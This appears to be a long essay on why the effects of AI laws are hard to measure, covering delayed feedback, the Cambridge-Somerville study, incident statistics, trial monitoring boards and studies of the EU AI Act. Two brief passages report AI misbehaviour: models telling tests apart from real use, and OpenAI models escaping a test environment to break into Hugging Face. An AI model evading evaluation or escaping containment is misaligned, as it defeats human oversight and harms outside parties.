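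The answer depends heavily on the rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024 and about 196 days for the period since 2019. Over two years, the faster rate gives an almost 300-fold increase and the slower one about a 13-fold increase. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. If that rate held, the length would grow at least ninefold over two years. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A system that can work on tasks 64 times as long also isn't necessarily 64 times as dangerous.

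Even at the slower rates, the first figures on a law's effects will describe systems that companies have already replaced. Tests can also become less informative. Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a laboratory could miss a dangerous ability that it would have found in an older model. But evidence that a regulator cannot hire enough engineers, or that companies treat fines as a running cost, will probably still matter after the models have changed.

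### Why so little evidence comes back

Even after a long delay, there may be little evidence of a policy's effects, because some of the outcomes people fear most, such as an AI-assisted pandemic, are rare or have never happened. If a law cut the yearly risk of a catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, most decades would pass without one whether or not the law existed.

There are also few laws to compare. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to manage AI risk were voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions were starting to make them legal requirements. Legislators in US states introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2024, but the laws that Bommasani and colleagues describe differ too much to serve as repeated trials of one policy. Utah requires some chatbots to identify themselves as artificial, while Colorado imposed a duty of care on companies that develop or use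 automated decision-making systems. States without such laws are also a poor comparison group, because a company that changes its chatbot for Utah may change it everywhere.

A precaution that works may leave nothing to observe. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If no novice builds such a weapon, the safeguards may have stopped someone, but it may also be that nobody tried, or that the models would have been no use to them even without the safeguards.

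Companies hold much of the existing evidence. Bommasani and colleagues find "systemic opacity" in the industry, with outsiders lacking information about where companies get their data, how they handle safety and security, how they test models before release, and what effects the models have afterwards. Bengio and colleagues say that AI-generated scams and fraud are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. Without such data, nobody can tell whether a law against these harms is working.

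People who promote a policy also tend to hear from those who like it. They talk regularly to colleagues, funders and sympathetic officials, whereas the owner of a small firm who dropped a product because of their rule has little reason to write to them. An organisation that hopes for a second grant has an incentive to describe the first as a success. The criminologist Joan McCord complained of a similar problem in her own field. In *Cures that harm* (2003), she wrote that many investigators of social programmes never ask whether a programme had adverse effects, and that no public data would let anyone check whether a given type of programme avoids harm.

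### How people respond to delayed results

Laboratory experiments suggest that people cope badly with delay even when they have good information. In Sterman's (1989) *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*, volunteers ordered equipment for a simulated economy, and it arrived after a delay. Most ordered too much while they waited and later cut back too far, which caused booms and slumps that steadier ordering would have avoided.

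In another experiment Sterman published that year, in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, teams ran a beer supply chain in which orders and deliveries took weeks to arrive. Customer demand rose once, from four cases a week to eight, and stayed there. The teams' costs still averaged about ten times those of a benchmark ordering rule.

A common mistake in such tasks is to forget about actions already taken that have not yet had an effect. Parliament could make this mistake with the Testing Act. Suppose it wants to reduce incidents from 40 a year to 30, and tightening the tests takes two years to work. In year zero it tightens them enough to prevent ten incidents a year. In year one there are still 40, so it tightens them by the same amount again. Incidents fall to 30 in year two but then to 20 in year three, and the country is paying for twice as much extra testing as parliament intended. To avoid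 this, parliament would have had to subtract from the 40 incidents in year one the ten that its earlier decision was already going to prevent.

Diehl and Sterman (1995), in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, varied the delay in an inventory-management task. People did worse when delays were longer and when their decisions had stronger side effects. In the hardest versions, many would have done better by doing nothing.

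Practice does not seem to solve the problem. In *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets* (1993), people repeatedly managed a new product in a simulated market. Their results improved on average but stayed far below what was possible, and complicated feedback hurt experienced players as much as beginners. The players had adjusted their rules of thumb without learning how the market worked.

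Players in these experiments could try again under the same conditions, but a legislature cannot. Legislators do have staff, critics and time to think, so their errors may be smaller than those in the laboratory. The experiments are better evidence that people overlook delayed effects than of how much damage this does in government.

In *Educating Intuition* (2001), the psychologist Robin Hogarth explained when people can rely on what experience has taught them. In a kind learning environment, they get quick and accurate feedback on their judgements. A weather forecaster who predicts rain for tomorrow learns the next day whether the forecast was right. In a wicked learning environment, feedback is missing, late or misleading, so people can grow more confident without becoming more accurate. Hogarth's example is a doctor in early twentieth-century New York who was famous for recognising typhoid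 before patients had clear symptoms. He felt their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease he predicted.

AI policy advocates soon find out whether a minister agreed to a meeting or a bill passed, and they can use this feedback to become very good at campaigning. Finding out whether the law reduced harm may take a decade, if it happens at all. Even if an advocate wins ten campaigns, the resulting laws may still have done more harm than good.

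### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

Joan McCord's warning about programmes that do harm came from her work on an experiment that began in the 1930s. Richard Clarke Cabot, a Harvard physician, wanted to keep boys in Cambridge and Somerville, Massachusetts, from turning to crime. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2022), in *Cohort Profile*, call his study the first randomised controlled experiment in criminology.

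Staff chose 650 boys aged 5 to 13 from working-class areas. They included similar numbers of "difficult" and "average" boys, so that taking part would not mark a boy out as a future criminal. Psychologists rated each boy on 142 characteristics, such as health and willingness to accept authority, then paired boys who were alike. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair would get help. Staff expected chance to even out any important differences that the ratings had missed.

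Counsellors started work in June 1939 and visited each boy about twice a month, for five and a half years on average. McCord (1978) reports in *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* that they provided tutoring for over half the boys, medical or psychiatric care for more than 100, and summer camp for a quarter. The control group received no special services. Wartime shortages cut the study to 253 pairs in 1942 and ended the programme in 1945.

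Researchers have followed up the participants four times:

| Follow-up | Years after the programme | Treated group compared with control group |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 3 | 96 boys with court appearances against 92, among the original 325 pairs; no significant difference |
| 1956 | 11 | 107 men with convictions for serious crime against 95; no significant difference |
| 1975–79 | 30 | More repeat offending, alcoholism, mental illness and early death |
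| 2016–18 | 72 | 231 deaths against 215; no significant difference |

If the research had stopped in 1956, people would have remembered the programme as useless but harmless. McCord began tracing the men in 1975, searching court, hospital and death records, and by 1979 she had found 494 of the 506. Among men with at least one conviction, those from the treated group were more likely to have two or more. Treated men were also more likely to show signs of alcoholism or mental illness, to have high blood pressure or heart trouble, to dislike their jobs, and to have died before 35.

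The men's own assessments suggested instead that the programme had helped them. But a man who remembers a kind counsellor cannot know how his life would have gone without one, and McCord could estimate that only from the control group.

McCord at first found some support for the idea that the programme had raised expectations it could not fulfil. She later blamed the summer camps, where boys may have encouraged each other's bad behaviour. *When interventions harm*, a 1999 paper she wrote with two colleagues, uses two controlled studies, one of them Cambridge-Somerville, to argue that bringing high-risk teenagers together can make their behaviour worse. The evidence about the camps is weaker than the evidence about the programme as a whole, because counsellors chose who went and may have picked boys who were already heading for trouble.

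Later researchers have been less sure that the programme did lasting harm. Welsh and colleagues point out that McCord ignored the pairing in her 1978 analysis and left out 26 missing men without checking whether they differed from the rest, although she compared pairs in a 1981 analysis. They also cite the criminologist Denise Gottfredson's observation that the control boys started with a slight advantage on 19 of 20 characteristics. Farrington and Hawkins suggested in 2019 that the harmful effects may have been rather weak.

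Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, tracked deaths up to the end of 2017. They estimated that the treated men's death rate was 1.05 times that of the controls, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.99 to 1.11. They concluded that the harm McCord had found did not persist into old age.

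This is only modestly reassuring, because most of the men would have died by 2017 in any case, so comparing total deaths could not reveal much. For deaths before the age of 40, the estimate was 1.15, with an interval from 0.55 to 2.43, so the programme could have nearly halved the risk or more than doubled it. The 2019 analysis also covered only deaths, so it could not test McCord's findings about crime and alcoholism.

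### What carries over to AI policy

The study's lesson for AI governance is that people can sincerely believe a programme helped them when similar people did better without it. A company that praises a voluntary scheme, a customer who feels safer because of a safety label, and a company that blames a rule for its poor sales may all be mistaken, because none of them can observe what would have happened without the scheme, label or rule. The study is not evidence that AI policies do harm. A law on model testing is very different from a summer camp for troubled boys, and it isn't certain that the boys' programme did harm.

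Cabot's staff also had 325 pairs of boys and could toss a coin to decide which boy in each pair joined the programme. A regulator could draw lots to decide which of several hundred small companies to inspect first, then compare those inspected with those still waiting. That would not work for a handful of leading developers, and nobody can observe the European Union without its AI Act for comparison. The boys' treatment also stayed much the same throughout the programme, whereas the models an AI law covers may change several times before anyone finishes studying the law.

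The time it takes to see results may also differ. Researchers waited decades to learn about the boys' careers and early deaths, and in 2022 Welsh and colleagues were still studying crime over the men's whole lives. Some harms from AI could show up much sooner. For example, if a safety rule led hospitals to rely on a faulty diagnostic system, doctors might notice the errors within weeks. A rule that gradually drove small developers out of business could take years to show its effects, and by then the surviving companies might be hard to challenge.

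## What a few observations can show

Even when a harm shows up quickly, officials may have only a few cases to judge it by, and small numbers rise and fall by chance. Suppose a small country passes its own version of the Testing Act. It has had an average of four serious AI incidents a year, a tenth of the number in the earlier example. The average will stay at four if the law is harmless, but rise to six if the law does harm, for instance because customers stop doing their own checks. After a year, officials want to tell from a single count whether the average is still four or has risen to six.

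### One year of incidents

If incidents happen independently, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly *k* incidents is λ*ᵏ*e^(−λ)/*k*!, where λ is the average. With an average of four, about one year in five has six or more incidents, so six in the first year would not be unusual even if the law were harmless.

A conventional test starts from the assumption that the law is harmless. It signals harm only if a count at least as high as the one observed would occur less than 5 per cent of the time under that assumption. Under a harmless law, the chance of eight or more incidents is 5.1 per cent, just over the limit, and the chance of nine or more is 2.1 per cent. The test therefore signals harm only if there are at least nine incidents.

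A harmful law that raises the average number of serious incidents by half, to six a year, produces nine or more in only 15 per cent of years. That 15 per cent is the test's statistical power, the probability that it detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists. A one-year test would therefore miss the harm 85 per cent of the time.

Counting for longer helps, because good and bad luck partly cancel out.

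| Years of counting | Average total if harmless | Average total if harmful | Alarm at | Chance of false alarm | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 2% | 15% |
| 3 | 12 | 18 | 19 | 4% | 44% |
| 5 | 20 | 30 | 29 | 3% | 60% |
| 7 | 28 | 42 | 38 | 4% | 75% |
| 9 | 36 | 54 | 47 | 4% | 85% |

Researchers often aim for 80 per cent power. The usual approximation, which assumes the count follows a bell curve, suggests that reaching it takes about seven years. The exact calculation gives 75 per cent power after seven years and doesn't pass 80 per cent until the ninth. The difference arises because incidents come in whole numbers, so the alarm threshold has to be slightly higher than the 5 per cent limit requires.

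### Updating a suspicion

The test treats six incidents the same as two, since both fall short of nine. Bayesian reasoning makes use of the count itself, by comparing how probable it is under each explanation:

- if the law is harmful: 6⁶e⁻⁶/6! = 16.1 per cent
- if the law is harmless: 4⁶e⁻⁴/6! = 10.4 per cent

Dividing the first probability by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 1.54, which means six incidents are about one and a half times as likely if the law does harm as if it doesn't.

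How suspicious the officials should now be depends on how suspicious they were before. Suppose they had put the chance of harm at 20 per cent, which is odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.54 for the year of evidence gives new odds of 0.385, which is a probability of 0.385/1.385, or 28 per cent.

For any count *k*, the likelihood ratio in this example is 1.5*ᵏ* × e⁻². Four incidents would lower the probability of harm to 15 per cent, and five would leave it almost unchanged. Nine would raise it only to 57 per cent, although nine is enough to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Significance at that level therefore doesn't mean that harm is 95 per cent certain.

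The ratios for successive years multiply, so with six incidents every year, the officials would reach 48 per cent after three years and pass 90 per cent in the ninth.

The officials' starting point is a judgement. Brian Potter's finding that about 11 per cent of US federal laws diverged substantially from expectations could inform it, though his figure is not a rate of harm. The answer also depends on the alternatives they consider. The calculation so far assumes that a harmless law has no effect on incidents. If the officials think such a law is equally likely to have no effect or to prevent one incident a year, six incidents become less likely under a harmless law. The likelihood ratio then rises to 2.1, and their suspicion that the law does harm rises to 34 per cent.

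### When the count changes for other reasons

These calculations assume that the country would still record four incidents a year if the law did no harm. A law that includes a duty to report may change that number. Suppose companies start reporting incidents they used to keep quiet about, so that records rise by half whether or not the law does harm. Officials should then expect six recorded incidents from a harmless law and nine from a harmful one. If they record six, the likelihood ratio is 0.57, and their suspicion that the law is harmful should fall from 20 to 12 per cent. An official who forgot about the reporting duty would instead raise it to 28 per cent, and might campaign against a harmless law.

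Wider use of AI changes the result in the same direction, by adding real incidents that the law didn't cause. If *m* is the number of incidents officials should expect under a harmless law, the likelihood ratio for *k* incidents becomes 1.5*ᵏ* × e^(−*m*/2). The table applies this to six incidents.

| What else changed | Average if harmless | Average if harmful | Likelihood ratio | Suspicion, starting at 20% |
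|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 6 | 1.54 | 28% |
| Use of AI grew by a quarter | 5 | 7.5 | 0.93 | 19% |
| Reporting raised records by half | 6 | 9 | 0.57 | 12% |
| Both | 7.5 | 11.25 | 0.27 | 6% |

In practice, nobody will know how much reporting has increased. If officials think it equally likely that the duty changed nothing or that it raised records by half, they have to average the probability of the count across those two cases. Six incidents then have a probability of 13.2 per cent under a harmless law and 12.6 per cent under a harmful one, a ratio of 0.95, so the count provides almost no evidence about whether the law is harmful.

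Real incident figures have these problems. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That 55 per cent rise is slightly more than the harmful law would cause. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* explains that more cases enter the records as companies deploy AI more widely. It also cites a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which counted 435 incidents in a single month at the start of 2026. That is more than the database recorded in all of 2025, so the totals evidently depend on what each project counts and how it searches. The database also keeps revising its figures for past years, so the baseline can change too, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and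 controversies* (2025) warns.

Laws that require incident reporting have to define an incident, and the definition affects the count. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that cover incident reporting for the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Under California's law, SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that a developer's loss of control over a model counts if it results in death or bodily injury. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't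 cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack, an omission that Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill as a state senator, calls a mistake.

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has since proposed that the law require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. If California agrees, recorded incidents could rise without AI becoming any more dangerous. But keeping the narrow definition would weaken the evidence. If the small country's law caught only half of all incidents, officials would be comparing an average of two with an average of three. Three recorded incidents would then give a likelihood ratio of 1.24, lower than the ratio six gave under the fuller count.

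### Years without an incident

Observing no harmful events limits how likely they can plausibly be, but it does not show that the danger has gone. The rule of three, a rule of thumb from medicine, gives the limit. If something has not happened in *n* independent trials, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. This is because, if the probability is *p*, the chance of no events in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. The approximation works well once *n* is above 30.

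If 300 companies use tested models for a year without a serious incident, the risk per company could still be as high as 1 per cent a year. For catastrophes, the upper bound falls very slowly because each year is a single trial. Thirty years without a catastrophe would be compatible with a risk of up to 10 per cent a year, and it would take 300 years without one to lower the bound to 1 per cent.

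Those thirty years would also show little about a law's effect. Suppose officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that a law doubles the yearly risk of catastrophe from 1 to 2 per cent. Thirty years without a catastrophe have a likelihood ratio of (0.98/0.99)³⁰, or 0.74, which lowers that chance to 16 per cent. In the small country, one year without incidents would lower it from 20 per cent to 3, provided that nothing else had changed, because people there had good reason to expect several.

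The count of zero also has to be accurate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends checking how thoroughly a study looked for harm, how many patients it covered and for how long. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99 per cent of people report no burglary with one where only 10 per cent do. Neither proves that there were no burglaries, but the first is much stronger evidence that they are rare.

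If companies report only a fraction *r* of their incidents, the bound becomes 3/(*rn*). With 300 companies and one incident in ten reported, the risk could be as high as 10 per cent a year instead of 1. For a similar reason, under regulatory guidance described in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety staff should not use voluntary reports to work out how common a side effect is. With AI, there is also the problem that 300 companies using the same model are not 300 independent trials, because a single flaw could affect all of them in the same week.

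### Results that point the wrong way

With noisy data, a study can find a statistically significant effect and get its direction wrong. In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) call this a type S (sign) error, and they call an exaggerated estimate a type M (magnitude) error. They start with a realistic guess at the true effect and ask what would happen if researchers repeated the same study many times.

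Suppose a law reduces the share of companies that have an AI incident in a given year by two percentage points. Researchers compare 50 companies covered by the law with 50 that are not, and about a fifth of them have an incident. The standard error of the comparison, a measure of how far the estimate typically differs from the true effect by chance, is √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8/50), or 8 percentage points.

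An estimate is significant at the 5 per cent level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means about 16 points. Let *D* be the true effect, *s* the standard error and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. The probabilities are:

- significant and in the right direction: 1 − Φ(1.96 − *D*/*s*) = 1 − Φ(1.71) = 4.4 per cent
- significant and in the wrong direction: Φ(−1.96 − *D*/*s*) = Φ(−2.21) = 1.4 per cent

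If 1,000 teams ran this study, about 57 would get a significant result. Roughly 14 of the 57, or 24 per cent, would report that a helpful law was doing harm. The other 43 would be right that the law helped but would credit it with at least eight times its true effect.

These numbers are close to those in a real case that Gelman and Carlin examine. A published study reported that women's voting preferences in the 2012 US election differed by 17 percentage points between phases of the menstrual cycle. Few voters change their minds during a campaign, so Gelman and Carlin thought a true difference of two points was at the upper end of what was plausible. With a true difference of that size and the study's standard error of 8.1 points, the power was 6 per cent. A significant result had a 24 per cent chance of being in the wrong direction, and on average it would exaggerate the effect by a factor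 of 9.7.

The method needs an estimate of the true effect from outside the study. If researchers used the study's own 17-point estimate, the study would look adequate. Few earlier studies of AI laws can supply an outside estimate, so an analyst has to try a range of assumptions. Anyone who assumes that AI laws have large effects will find small studies more convincing.

Sign errors become a serious problem only when power drops below about 10 per cent, while exaggeration starts below about 50 per cent. The small country's one-year test has 15 per cent power, so exaggeration is the greater danger. When a harmful law sets off the alarm, the count averages about ten, which is six more than the usual four, but the true excess is two. Officials who treated the excess of six as the law's true effect would be right that the law was harmful but would think it three times as harmful as it is.

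### False alarms and missed harm

If the officials flagged a law after fewer incidents, they would catch more harmful laws but also flag more harmless ones.

| Alarm at | Chance of alarm if harmless | Chance of alarm if harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 5 incidents | 37% | 71% |
| 6 incidents | 21% | 55% |
| 7 incidents | 11% | 39% |
| 8 incidents | 5% | 26% |
| 9 incidents | 2% | 15% |

No row is good, because one year's count contains too little information. More data would reduce both kinds of error, but moving the alarm threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

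The best row depends on how bad each error is. A law that leaves the number of incidents unchanged may still be worth having, for instance because regulators learn from the test results. If dropping such a law would be as bad as keeping a harmful one, officials should act only once harm is more likely than not. Starting from a suspicion of 20 per cent, they need a likelihood ratio above 4, which means nine incidents. If keeping a harmful law is four times as bad, a ratio above 1 is enough, and they should act at five incidents.

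The 5 per cent convention does not account for these costs or for what follows an alarm. If five incidents prompt an inspector to spend a week reading the reports, a false alarm wastes a week, but if they trigger automatic repeal, the country loses a harmless law in more than a third of years.

### How clinical trials decide when to stop

Medical researchers face this choice while patients are still receiving the treatment, and they often ask an independent group for advice. *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, describes how these committees work. The company or institution running the trial appoints experts, including a statistician, to review the results as they come in and recommend whether to continue, change or stop the trial. They are often the only people who can see which patients received which treatment.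 Members should have no financial stake in the outcome, and people known for strong views on the treatment are usually unsuitable. Ideally, before the first patient joins, the committee agrees a written charter that sets out when it will meet and what it will examine.

Each look at the data is another chance for a false alarm. If the small country ran a separate test every year, with the alarm set at nine incidents, a harmless law would have a 19 per cent chance of setting it off at least once in ten years. Trials therefore set a stricter standard for early looks. The protocol for a trial in stroke patients, *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART) after stroke*, suggests stopping only for a difference of about three standard errors, which is strict enough that the number of looks matters little.

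Stopping a trial early often requires less proof for harm than for benefit. In its guidance, the FDA considers this usually appropriate. Tyson, Pedroza and colleagues (2016), in *Stopping guidelines for an effectiveness trial*, agree that it is prudent, since it protects patients and saves money for better treatments. But they warn that early results tend to be more extreme than final ones. A board that wrongly rejects a good treatment may harm many future patients, who will never receive it.

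The FEAST trial of emergency treatment for African children shows how a board can use this flexibility. Hospitals in rich countries routinely gave children in shock a rapid infusion of fluid, while many African hospitals did not. The trial compared the two approaches in children with severe fever and poor circulation. *When enough is enough* (Todd, Heyderman and colleagues, 2013) describes what the board saw at each meeting. A risk ratio below 1 means that fewer children died with the rapid infusion.

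| Meeting | Children | Deaths | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 406 | 44 | 0.70 (0.40 to 1.24) |
| October 2009 | 844 | 89 | 0.92 (0.61 to 1.39) |
| January 2010 | 1,337 | 139 | 1.13 (0.78 to 1.58) |
| July 2010 | 2,196 | 204 | 1.32 (0.98 to 1.77) |
| January 2011 | 2,987 | 271 | 1.46 (1.13 to 1.90) |

After 44 deaths, the treatment seemed to be saving lives. Chance could easily have produced that apparent benefit, and by the last meeting the data instead showed an increase in deaths of nearly half. The board monitoring the trial had agreed to declare a benefit only if the *P* value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the treatment had no effect, fell below 0.002. It had set no threshold for harm. In January 2011 the *P* value was 0.004, and the board recommended stopping the trial at once because it required less evidence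 to conclude that the treatment was harmful than to conclude that it was beneficial.

The independence that protected the trial also had a drawback. In July 2010, when the interim results already suggested harm, the investigators proposed doubling the first dose of fluid. The board raised no objection, because any comment might have revealed the results. Todd and colleagues report that some investigators took its approval as evidence that the treatment worked.

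Not every trial requires less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. A cardiac arrest trial, *DOuble SEquential External Defibrillation for Refractory Ventricular Fibrillation (DOSE VF)*, would stop for harm only at a one-sided *P* value below 0.0005. A sepsis trial, *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation*, set a threshold for benefit but none for safety. By contrast, a bowel cancer trial, *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery*, had a rule, fixed in advance, that it would end after the first review if major complications were at least 20 per cent higher in the group receiving the new treatment. The researchers could overrule the monitoring board, but they had to tell the ethics committee.

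### Why laws rarely have a monitoring board

The most basic obstacle is the lack of a control group, because a law usually applies to everyone at once. A board reviewing the small country's law would have to estimate how many incidents there would have been without it, and its members would disagree about reporting and the growth of AI before they could assess the law itself. The board would also have very little data. The FEAST board had data on 271 deaths at its last meeting, while the small country would take more than 40 years to accumulate that many incidents, even under a harmful law.

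Confidentiality would also be hard to copy. Doctors in a trial can't change their behaviour in response to interim results they haven't seen, but companies, campaigners and journalists learn about AI incidents as they happen, and often argue about the causes before any board could meet. People who know the subject well but have no strong views or financial interests are hard to find in AI policy, where many experts work for developers or campaign for particular laws.

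A government would also find the board's advice harder to act on. The people running a trial can stop enrolling patients the same day and return to standard care. A government usually needs a vote to repeal a law, companies will already have paid to comply, and the parties may not agree on what to return to. Ministers who passed the law also have a reason to avoid finding out whether it does harm. A trial's sponsor may be reluctant too, but regulators and ethics committees can press it to appoint a board, while a legislature generally answers only to voters.

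A parliament could still borrow parts of the system. It could decide in advance which incidents will count and how much evidence of harm would prompt a closer look, and it could appoint reviewers who had no part in passing the law. These steps would make it harder for either side to choose its standard of proof after seeing the count, though they would not give the small country more incidents to learn from.

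## Measured effects of the EU AI Act and of chip export controls

When a law applies to everyone at once, there is no control group, so economists have to use places, companies or periods that the law did not affect as a substitute. Several have done this for the EU AI Act, and their results seem to conflict. US controls on selling AI chips to China have been in force for longer, but the dispute over them is mostly about how to interpret a few agreed facts.

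### How to estimate a counterfactual

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a place that adopts a law with the change over the same period in a place that doesn't. The estimated effect is

(*E*₁ − *E*₀) − (*C*₁ − *C*₀),

where *E* is the outcome in the place with the law, *C* is the outcome in the comparison place, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after. The subtraction removes lasting differences between the two places and anything that changed both equally. It works only under an assumption called parallel trends, which is that the outcome would have changed by the same amount in both places if neither had adopted the law. Researchers can check whether the trends were parallel beforehand, but not whether they would have stayed that way.

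The estimated effect of the Act can also depend on whether growth is measured in number of companies or as a percentage. Suppose the number of new AI companies per year rises from 100 to 150 in Europe and from 300 to 420 in the United States. Europe's increase is 70 companies smaller, but its growth rate is 10 percentage points higher. The researcher has to assume that, without the Act, Europe would have matched either America's increase or its growth rate, and the data cannot show which assumption is right.

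The comparison place must also be unaffected by the law. The AI Act covers American companies that sell in Europe, so the United States is an imperfect comparison. If the Act discouraged companies in both places, the method would understate the damage. Relocation would make the method overstate it. If ten start-ups move from Europe to America, the gap between the two places widens by twenty, although the total number of start-ups is unchanged.

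Synthetic control replaces the single comparison place with a weighted average of several. Researchers choose weights that add up to one and make the average follow the history of the place that adopted the law as closely as possible. The estimated effect is the gap between that place and the average after the law. This assumes that the two would have continued to match without the law, and that nothing else happened only to the place that adopted it at the same time. To judge whether the gap could be due to chance, researchers repeat the calculation for each comparison place as if it had adopted the law instead, then see how the real gap ranks among the results.

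An event study measures how share prices react to news. If a company's shares rise 2 per cent on a day when their usual relationship with the market predicts a rise of 0.5 per cent, the remaining 1.5 per cent is the abnormal return. Attributing that return to the news requires that investors learned the news that day, that nothing else important happened to the company that day, and that investors judged the effect on profits roughly correctly.

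This method works best for sudden events. Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* summarises research by Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues into Italy's unexpected ban on ChatGPT on 31 March 2023. They compared matched European companies and found that Italian ones with more exposure to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7 per cent during the ban. The AI Act was much less of a surprise, because the Commission had already published an AI strategy and a white paper before proposing it in April 2021.

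### Four outcomes

The main studies of the AI Act measure different things over different periods.

| Outcome | Period | Comparison | Result in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI patent applications | 2021 against 2016–20 | United States and rest of the world | Grew faster than in the US, slightly slower than elsewhere |
| New AI start-ups | 2005–2023, divided at April 2021 | Mainly the United States | Fell relative to the US |
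| Share prices | Around the April 2021 proposal | Companies with less EU presence or slower AI hiring | Higher returns for companies with more of both |
| AI in healthcare | Six years around the announcement | Earlier years and other countries | No sustained significant change in most data |

### Patents

In the London School of Economics discussion paper *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) examine about 102,000 applications to the European Patent Office for core AI techniques such as neural networks. EU applications were 97.9 per cent higher in 2021 than their average over the previous five years, compared with increases of 78.6 per cent for American applications and 102.3 per cent for those from the rest of the world.

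The estimated effect is a gain of 19.3 percentage points when the comparison is the United States, and a loss of 4.4 points when it is the rest of the world. Tomić and Dragičević emphasise the American comparison and conclude that the EU outperformed. They also point out that the number of AI patents never fell, which they consider enough to reject the strongest claims that regulation kills innovation. But in a field that is doubling in size, the number of patents would still rise even if a law cut growth by a third.

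The synthetic EU is half United States, and the rest is the United Kingdom, South Korea and Switzerland. The real EU's share of core-AI patents was 3.8 percentage points higher than the synthetic one's. This ranked seventh among twelve results, the real one and eleven placebos, which gives a *P* value of 7/12, or 0.58, so chance could easily have produced it. With so few countries, the smallest possible *P* value is 1/12, or 0.083, so the test could not have reached the usual 5 per cent level however large the effect. Before 2021, the synthetic EU typically missed the real one by 0.050. If the scale is the same, that is 5 percentage points, which is larger than the estimated effect.

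Both comparisons include only one year after the proposal. A company that applied for a patent in 2021 had probably begun the research before it knew what the proposal contained. Tomić and Dragičević acknowledge that they cannot make strong claims from a single year, and say they do not rely on synthetic control alone.

Tomić and Dragičević list EU technology spending among the policies that accompanied the AI Act, including the €43 billion Chips Act and about €15.3 billion from a research programme. They tried to separate the effects of regulation and industrial policy, but the correlation between the two exceeded 0.95, which made the estimates unstable. They therefore treat their result as the effect of the whole package. If subsidies raised patenting by 20 per cent and the Act lowered it by 10 per cent, they would see only the net increase.

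They suggest that companies were responding to years of policy signals rather than to the proposal itself, because the number of AI patents followed the cumulative number of EU policy documents on AI more closely than the date of the proposal. But a cumulative total can only rise, and AI patents were also rising in countries where few companies read EU policy documents. If they are right, the other comparisons have a problem, because companies would already have been responding during the baseline years.

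The same paper also compares research and development spending, with less favourable results. Between 2018–20 and 2021–23, spending rose from 2.13 to 2.22 per cent of GDP in the EU and from 3.21 to 3.55 per cent in the United States. Difference-in-differences would give a loss of 0.25 percentage points for the EU relative to the United States. Tomić and Dragičević point out that the gap had been widening since 2005 and did not widen faster after any of the laws they studied. Because the trends were not parallel before the AI Act, there is good reason not to blame the Act for the loss. Their patent comparison needs the same check. When they tested it by moving the start of the Act three years earlier, they already saw an effect. They interpret this as anticipation, but it could equally mean that EU and American patenting were on different paths before the Act.

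They also estimate that strict regulation explains only 1.7 per cent of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States, with a confidence interval from −4.0 to 9.7 per cent. The estimate uses an index of general product-market rules in 33 countries from 2005 to 2023. It is evidence against blaming regulation for the whole gap, but it is almost no evidence about the effects of the AI Act, whose first duties took effect after that period.

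### Start-ups

Data on new companies suggest that the Act, or the prospect of it, did some damage. A difference-in-differences comparison of more than 55,000 AI start-ups from 2005 to 2023, recorded in the commercial database Crunchbase, shows a significant fall in EU start-up formation relative to the United States after April 2021. The result held in several further checks, some of which included the rest of the world or accounted for the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The GDPR coincided with only a slight and temporary fall.

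OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, in the "after" period. If the boom that followed helped American founders more than European ones, because they were closer to the leading developers and to investors, the estimated effect of the Act would include some of that difference. Such databases also add many young companies late. If Crunchbase takes longer to find European start-ups than American ones, the most recent years will show a fall that later disappears.

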